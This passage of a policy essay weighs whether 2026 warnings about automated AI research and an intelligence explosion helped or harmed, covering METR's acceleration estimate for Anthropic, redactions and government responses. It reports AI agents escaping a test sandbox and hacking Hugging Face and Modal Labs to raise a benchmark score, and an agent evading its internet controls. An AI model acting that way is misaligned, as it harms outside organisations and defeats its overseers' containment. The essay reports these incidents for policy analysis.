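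After the June post, the technology analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest very large first funding rounds had gone to start-ups working on self-improvement. Ricursive Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence had raised their money by May, so the post can't have caused those investments. Altman's livestream might have encouraged them, since it came before both companies announced their funding. This is speculation, but it is at least as plausible as the idea that investors were responding to Yudkowsky. If public statements about automated AI research do draw in new competitors, the developers' statements are more likely to do so than warnings are, because they come with evidence that somebody is already succeeding.

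If everyone has already heard the message from developers, an outside warning does little harm, but it also does little good. People who use this redundancy argument to defend warnings still have to show that a warning helps, which means showing that people who might restrain AI learn more from it than people who build AI do.

It may do so by being easier to believe. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has doubled the pace of progress at a leading company. The company would announce this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because the claim attracts investors. Hearing the announcement should raise her estimate only to 27%. An independent evaluator would confirm the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so that confirmation should then raise her estimate to 75%. An engineer at a rival company who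 has seen AI speed up her own work might start at 90%, and the same two statements would raise her estimate to 99%.

In this invented example, the outsider changes the legislator's mind far more than the engineer's. But an investor or finance minister who starts at 20% will also end at 75%, and may want to build AI that speeds up its own development.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR, the group that tests AI models, published the closest thing so far to independent confirmation. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models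 for the work.

The main measurement METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

Accounts of the report give different ranges for this result because METR gave several, each measuring something different. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure is 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied the method, for example by leaving out certain models, its estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9, though most stayed near 2. METR's staff also judged from all the evidence, including what they couldn't publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential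 RSI in 2027*, calls this last range a confidence interval, although it came from staff judgement.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes the models of all developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores a poor standard of comparison.

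Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident Anthropic hadn't simply begun to increase its training compute faster. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research, but called this substantially uncertain. Taken literally, the guess means that if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR thought other causes had mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

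Toby Ord objected that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. He calculated that, after allowing for that jump, the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez reports that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. That is true, but it doesn't answer Ord's point about the scores, and outsiders can't examine the other reasons. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but his own partial check using public data convinced him of it.

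Another limitation is that the index mostly measures tasks with easily checked answers. Nobody knows whether messier work has sped up as much.

### Experts who had already heard the claim

The report had a large effect on people who follow AI closely. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how AI might escape human control, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times in 2026 and said he had been seriously wrong. Shlegeris now put the chance that AI companies would build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. In 2020 she had asked readers not to spread her draft report on timelines too widely. She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

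Mowshowitz couldn't see why they were surprised. He wrote that people inside the companies "were already shouting from the rooftops" that their private information was alarming. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and a later one of 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Mowshowitz, careful readers of these documents would have had to adjust their estimates only slightly to reach 1.9.

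If the redundancy argument held completely, specialists like Greenblatt would have learned almost nothing from METR. They had access to the companies' statements and evidently discounted them. However, they changed their minds partly because of METR's new data rather than its reputation. METR included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. With only the public models, a reader could still attribute the faster progress to a single jump at Mythos, but the later models make that explanation harder to believe.

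METR also wasn't fully independent, since it relied on Anthropic for its data. If that raised METR's chance of confirming a false claim from 10% to 30%, the legislator in the earlier example should be only 50% confident that the claim is true. But METR had shown some willingness to contradict the company. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the same risk didn't adequately support its conclusions, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

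Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Cotra all work on making AI safe, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a rival company or a government would respond. The finding reached a wider audience through the American radio program Marketplace, which quoted Rachel Steratore, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, as saying that now was the time to prepare.

### What the redactions protected

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and its stated aim was to take out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to explain whether its findings depended on them.

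Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision that day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also gave a commercial reason. The two reasons are hard to separate, because a method that would make the race more dangerous if a rival copied it would also be valuable to that rival.

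The redactions guard against data and idea hazards. If Anthropic has found a way to divide work between Claude and its researchers, or a type of experiment that Claude runs unusually well, competitors can't copy it from the report. MIRI and Conjecture practised the same kind of secrecy, but Anthropic clearly has something worth copying.

They don't reduce the attention hazard, which comes from the findings METR was free to publish. A competitor can still learn that a leading company has roughly doubled its pace, that faster growth in training compute isn't the main reason, and that AI's help probably is. METR also reported no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within twelve months, though it was not confident of this because its view had changed several times. An executive deciding whether to spend another billion dollars on research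 agents would find these findings more useful than most essays about an intelligence explosion.

Outsiders can use the headline figure to estimate how much additional research labour it implies. Cotra began with the fact that progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of it and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve about three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and experiment compute doesn't grow faster than before, tripling the output requires 3², or nine, times as much research labour. Using a range of assumptions, Cotra arrived at four to nine times. She then raised her estimate to around ten because good ideas get harder to find.

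On this calculation, each researcher at Anthropic had, in effect, ten days of working time for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about twelve, in informal polls. The agreement shouldn't carry much weight, because METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence and Cotra described her own number as very uncertain.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had made a similar calculation using the code figure that Anthropic published in June. Assuming that the extra code was as good and as concise as before, he concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He noted that some of his colleagues disagreed and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. Neither calculation would help anyone build a better model, but both could persuade a sceptical investor or official that the technology is further along than they thought.

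### What the public lost

If Ord is right about the test scores, the public evidence supports a speed-up of about 1.4, and anyone who believes METR's higher figure has to trust redacted evidence that METR can't share. METR acknowledged this, and added that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted material. Other experts, who might interpret it differently, can't see it.

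Relying on the company's own summary would be worse. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

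The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at that point. By Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if overall progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says they might already have crossed the threshold.

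This counts against the redundancy argument more than the experts' surprise does. Developers announce their goals and some figures about their progress, but not necessarily how close they are to a threshold at which they have promised to act. An outsider with access can add that information even when everybody already knows the goal.

Government officials could see the redacted evidence without competitors seeing it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should read the full assessment. A confidential briefing would serve the same purpose if the company agreed to it. Either would help inform the people best able to regulate AI, and would keep most of the protection the redactions provide as long as the officials didn't leak the evidence.

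### What a rival might do with the report

METR's finding differs from most earlier warnings because it describes one competitor's position. In the formal race models, publishing that kind of information can make a race safer or more dangerous, and METR's report could do either. OpenAI might conclude that it has to hurry, or that it doesn't because its own agents are producing similar gains.

METR's report contained less new information for OpenAI than for a smaller company. OpenAI had made automated research its central aim a year earlier, and by August its researchers were already using agents heavily. But a smaller company could do less with the information, because it can rent Claude but not the unreleased models that Anthropic's researchers use, and it has far less computing power for experiments.

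If OpenAI now brought its March 2028 target forward, or moved computing power from customers to research agents, METR's report would be only one possible cause. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and its figure for Claude's share of research in September, and it raised about $107 billion two weeks after METR published. Any of these would give a competitor reason to hurry. An internal memo that cited METR would be good evidence, as al-Zawahiri's memo was. Without such a memo, it matters more whether the report led rivals to increase their effort, because in the invented example of ten builders and a thousand cautious readers, even a rise of about a tenth can cancel the benefit of a warning.

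The clearest response came from Anthropic, which Rodriguez reports acknowledged in a later version of its stock-market filing that it had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR may have hastened this admission, but it probably didn't cause it. Anthropic had already told investors that it might soon cross the threshold, and on the day METR published, McCandlish promised a report on the subject. Under the company's own plan, crossing the threshold should lead to stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its internal AI development. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic described no specific steps in the filing and wrote only that it was evaluating the implications.

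## 2026: developers warn and governments respond

In 2026 many of the people warning about an intelligence explosion were building the AI that might cause one. The warnings came from the leading developers, so they can't have given those developers the idea of automating AI research, but they could still have changed what governments did. Governments did respond, though it is hard to tell whether they were responding to the warnings, because in July OpenAI's agents had also broken into other companies' computers.

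### A letter, an essay, a paper and a post

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. They didn't ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, but wanted a way to slow down if it became necessary. They argued that no company or country could do so alone.

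The signatories included some of the most senior people in the industry, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that by the next day the letter had 1,224 signatures and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. OpenAI's endorsement was cautious, since it expected the world to need a slower pace only "at some point in the future". akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user who saved a copy of the list on the first day, counted 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, so some employees apparently thought that signing by name could hurt them.

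Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. Since about that summer AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

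1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking it.

Anthropic committed to the first step, letting evaluators in, without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised to match it, and Demis Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But letting evaluators in doesn't slow AI down by itself. The steps that would slow it down depended on other people, and the second step might require the government to exempt the companies from antitrust law, as the Associated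 Press (2026) explained in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*.

Amodei had not signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause, and he still thought it had made little sense. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or attack anyone effectively, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study during the extra time. His argument is reasonable for technical research but poor for governments, which could have spent the time working out how to verify an international agreement. In July 2026 he and his colleagues were still asking for someone to start that work.

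On 28 September a group including Geoffrey Hinton, Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic published a white paper on the intelligence explosion. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports the group's estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. In one scenario, a year of progress takes a few weeks. The group also said that an explosion was far from certain, because limited computing power, long training runs or diminishing returns might prevent it. They asked governments for mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators, more insight into how far companies had automated their research, and ways to pause that work if necessary.

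In November Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of AI that improved itself without limits. The year before, he had co-written the paper arguing that rivals would sabotage any American attempt to monopolise superintelligence. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complaining that Wang said nothing about Meta slowing down or the government making it do so. The complaint is fair, because Wang urged the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" without saying which. Of the four warnings, his comes closest to the message that worried Karnofsky in 2023, one that vividly describes AI's power but gives a cautious reader little to do about it.

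### The race the White House was already running

Trump had taken his position before any of these four warnings appeared. In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he wrote that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order also set up some monitoring. Developers can volunteer to show the government powerful new models up to 30 days early, down from 90 days in a draft, according to giga.law's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. The National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

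On 29 September, the day after the white paper, Trump hosted a lunch for the industry's leaders. He signed a one-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company promised controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes.

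The accord contains a weaker version of the first step in Amodei's plan and little of the other two. It provides for auditors who visit, while Amodei proposed evaluators with a desk and a company laptop. The companies agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, which is part of his second step, but not to limit how fast they develop AI.

"Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said at the same event, adding that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The remark resembles Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, but it doesn't prove that Trump had learned from the warnings that the winner takes all, because he may have meant AI in general. That day he had also signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". The order,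 printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as the technologies that the old one covered, which include ordinary tools such as spam filters.

The government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the warnings encouraged the government. It opens by saying that America is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win. It then highlights three executive orders: faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and the Genesis Mission for automating science. All three date from 2025, so the 2026 warnings did not prompt them. The new name seems to have had more to do with public opinion. The *Hindustan Times* says that Trump was trying to improve AI's image, and cites a poll in which 73% of respondents would oppose a new data centre in their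 community.

The "Super Intelligence Force" is harder to classify. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head it. Trump had earlier said he would choose somebody to oversee the accord, which suggests that Clayton's job is monitoring. But the force's name and the choice of an intelligence chief to lead it would fit a crash programme equally well.

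Trump also refused to slow AI development, saying late in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. By then, Amodei, Altman and more than a thousand of their employees had asked for a way to slow it, or at least for help in designing one.

### Twenty-two leaders and the countries that were missing

At the United Nations on 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement that explicitly cites the warnings. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which refers to AI systems that have gained unauthorised access to real computers and to "leading scientists and executives" who fear that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The 22 signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation,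 and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call countries together when AI reached certain levels of ability.

The statement came nine days after Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Governments issued the statement fairly quickly, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains that it binds nobody, creates no institution and doesn't specify the levels of ability. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American companies, so the leaders who called for control had no direct authority over the people who gave the warning.

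This is roughly what the asymmetric-audience argument predicts. But the United Arab Emirates signed while building one of the world's largest data-centre campuses, so the division isn't between countries that want AI and those that fear it.

In *We must pressure AI companies*, Mark Brakel (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the statement as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies couldn't manage AI's risks alone. This is too generous, because 28 countries, including the United States and China, had already agreed at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should cooperate. The 22 leaders asked for more in 2026, but without the United States and China, the two most important countries. Brakel makes a better point in calling for governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.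 Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had urged this a week before the statement, but the leaders didn't mention it.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had put "runaway artificial intelligence" first among three existential threats on 16 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that, on the day of the leaders' statement, the UN's scientific panel on AI released a brief about the risk of losing human control. The panel could hardly have written and agreed on the brief in the nine days after Amodei's essay, so at least some of the UN's attention had an earlier cause.

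American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump met Xi Jinping that week, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, according to The Express Tribune. These talks are the most relevant of the responses, even though talking doesn't slow either country, because a country that races out of fear of its rival needs some way to learn what the rival is doing. In 2025 Vance wanted to know whether China would pause if America did, and American officials could use the dialogue to ask.

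### Lawmakers who wanted to slow down

On 4 September the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI wrote an open letter to the developers, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They called the recent behaviour of AI systems "a warning shot to us all", and said that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They gave the incidents as their reason, but took the remedy, including its wording, from the employees' letter of July.

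Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would forbid the development of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency for AI. In response to Wang's post in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers at AI companies would have to warn Congress before it acted, and Sanders, citing Hinton, called on the new Democratic majority to pause advanced AI and pass a moratorium on data centres.

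Wang's post can't have given Sanders the idea for his bill, which he had introduced two months earlier, but it gave him an occasion to promote it. Introducing a bill also requires little of its sponsors, and Trump could veto one that passed. But Ansari said she wanted to ban superintelligence after hearing a developer describe its power, and most earlier episodes included no such response from an elected official.

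### Warnings or break-ins?

The break-in by OpenAI's agents happened before all four warnings. On 21 July the company revealed that the agents had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had hacked other organisations during tests. These incidents, rather than the warnings, could explain the responses in September.

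The measures proposed in each response are a clue to what prompted it. A government worried about break-ins will want better containment and incident reports, while only somebody who has heard about automated AI research has a reason to ask for limits on how fast AI improves AI. The next table sorts the responses by likely effect and includes the reasons that the people responsible stated or implied.

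| Response in 2026 | Type | Apparent reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order on early access to models, 2 June | Monitoring | Security risks from advanced AI |
| State lawmakers' letter, 4 September | Slowing down, by request | AI systems going rogue |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Slowing down, if it becomes law | Loss of control; Sanders later cited Hinton |
| *A Call for Control*, 21 September | Monitoring | Incidents and warnings |
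| US–China dialogue, September | Monitoring | Incidents, to judge by the new channel |
| White House accord, 29 September | Monitoring | Public trust; it includes controls against hacking |
| Order renaming AI, 29 September | No change | AI's progress and promise |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Unclear | Oversight of the accord, probably |

On this evidence, the break-ins shaped the official responses more than the warnings did. The accord has a specific control against models that hack or gain unintended access, but nothing in its four layers limits automated research. The leaders' statement mentions the incidents before the warnings.

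The timing also suggests that the break-ins did more than the warnings to prompt governments to act. In early June, before the break-ins, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which Jack Clark and Marina Favaro called for a way for companies to verify that their rivals had really slowed down. Newspapers including The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered it. No government is known to have taken up the proposal in the seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. In the ten weeks afterwards, state lawmakers, members of Congress, 22 national and European leaders and the White House all acted in some way. The comparison is imperfect because the later warnings also had more senior authors and more evidence behind them.

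The governments' response may also have had more than one cause. Amodei wrote that the Hugging Face break-in was easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Without years of warnings, officials might have treated it as an ordinary security failure and told OpenAI to fix its test environment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a joint statement by world leaders was 5% after warnings alone, 10% after a break-in alone and 40% after both. Removing the warnings would then lower the chance by 30 points, and removing the break-in would lower it by 35. These effects add up to more than 40 points because the warnings and the break-in each made the other more effective. In this example, the warnings make a large difference even though the break-in matters more.

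Break-ins can also draw people towards a technology. A defence ministry that learns how hundreds of AI agents cooperated in a cyberattack has seen a weapon demonstrated, which is more persuasive than an essay. Amodei then forecast in his essay that a similar but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He meant this as a reason to slow down, but a general could read it as a reason to acquire such a swarm within that time. Under the June order, the agency that sees the new models first also conducts cyber espionage, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is monitoring the technology or pursuing it.

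### What made developers stop

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after accidents. OpenAI stopped training its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Altman said the break-in forced the pause and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In August Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after finding that its models had broken into three organisations.

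In September, OpenAI responded more strongly to a small accident than to Amodei's argument. On the 12th, Altman responded to the argument by agreeing publicly that "we need to pace the frontier", and OpenAI promised to give evaluators access. On the 20th, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the controls on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. By the 25th, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI had decided to pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use.

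The arguments probably affected how OpenAI reacted to its accidents. A company that had never thought about losing control of AI might have repaired the filter and carried on the same afternoon. OpenAI's leaders had spent more than a decade describing what an uncontrollable AI might do, and Altman was already talking in July about giving society time to adapt. Even so, the record gives little reason to hope that developers will slow down before something goes wrong. There might be no small accident before an intelligence explosion, and the white paper warned that once an explosion began, "the window for action may close".

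### Slowing down and staying ahead

Amodei wanted to slow frontier AI development without giving up the American lead. Anthropic had argued for that lead in a separate paper about AI leadership in 2028, which described a future in which the United States fails to close loopholes in its chip controls, Chinese companies catch up or pull ahead, and authoritarian governments set the rules for AI. The company was thus warning about a race while advising the US government on how to win it.

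The two aims conflict less than they seem to. If American developers are nine months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers keep going at full speed, the gap shrinks by half a month's progress every month and closes after eighteen months. If tighter chip controls also slow the Chinese developers by a quarter, the gap lasts thirty-six months. On this view, a longer lead allows more caution, as Aschenbrenner argued in 2024.

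The plan fails if China responds to the controls with a national programme that restores its former speed. The gap would again last only eighteen months, and the two governments would trust each other less. The plan also depends on the United States being willing to use up its lead, but a president who sees no benefit in coming second may prefer to keep it.

Policy groups in Washington were combining restraint with competition before the 2026 warnings. By early 2025 the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster technological progress, was proposing special zones where companies could build enormous data centres quickly, with stronger security as a condition of government help. The whole package would speed up American AI and make it harder to steal, but an official who adopted only the data-centre part would speed it up without the added security. Building is usually more popular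 in Washington because it brings investment, whereas security and disclosure mostly bring costs.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, tries to design rules that would slow automated AI research. The group favours a limit on the total risk a company may create, measured by outside assessors, who would need to know which uses of AI count as automated AI research. Its example is a limit of 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, which would still allow a risk of about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). Nobody knows how to measure such a risk to the nearest percentage point. A cruder limit, such as a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, would be easier to check.

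### When the warners are the builders

The 2026 warnings could only have done harm by influencing readers other than the leading developers, mainly governments, investors and smaller companies. The public record up to November shows no new government crash programme. Trump already wanted to win the AI race before the warnings, and he still did afterwards. A few months is a short time to judge this, though, because a secret project might stay hidden for years and an ordinary one would first need a budget.

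Warnings may be more dangerous when they come from AI developers than from philosophers. A minister in 1965 could dismiss Good as speculating, but OpenAI's chief scientist and METR's report on Anthropic give a minister today much better reason to believe that the technology is near. A government needs that belief to start a crash programme, but also to pass a serious law. The 22 leaders cited executives as well as scientists, so the developers' authority helped persuade them of the case for control.

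The asymmetric-audience argument rests on the assumption that people who can build AI will respond to a warning by building it. More than a thousand of them instead asked for a way to slow down, which counts against the simplest version of that assumption. But their request required little of them unless others agreed to it, and they went back to work on the next model in the meantime. Critics of Anthropic objected to this when the company sold shares in November. The employees would reply that stopping alone would give the lead to somebody less careful, as OpenAI's founders had thought about Google in 2015.
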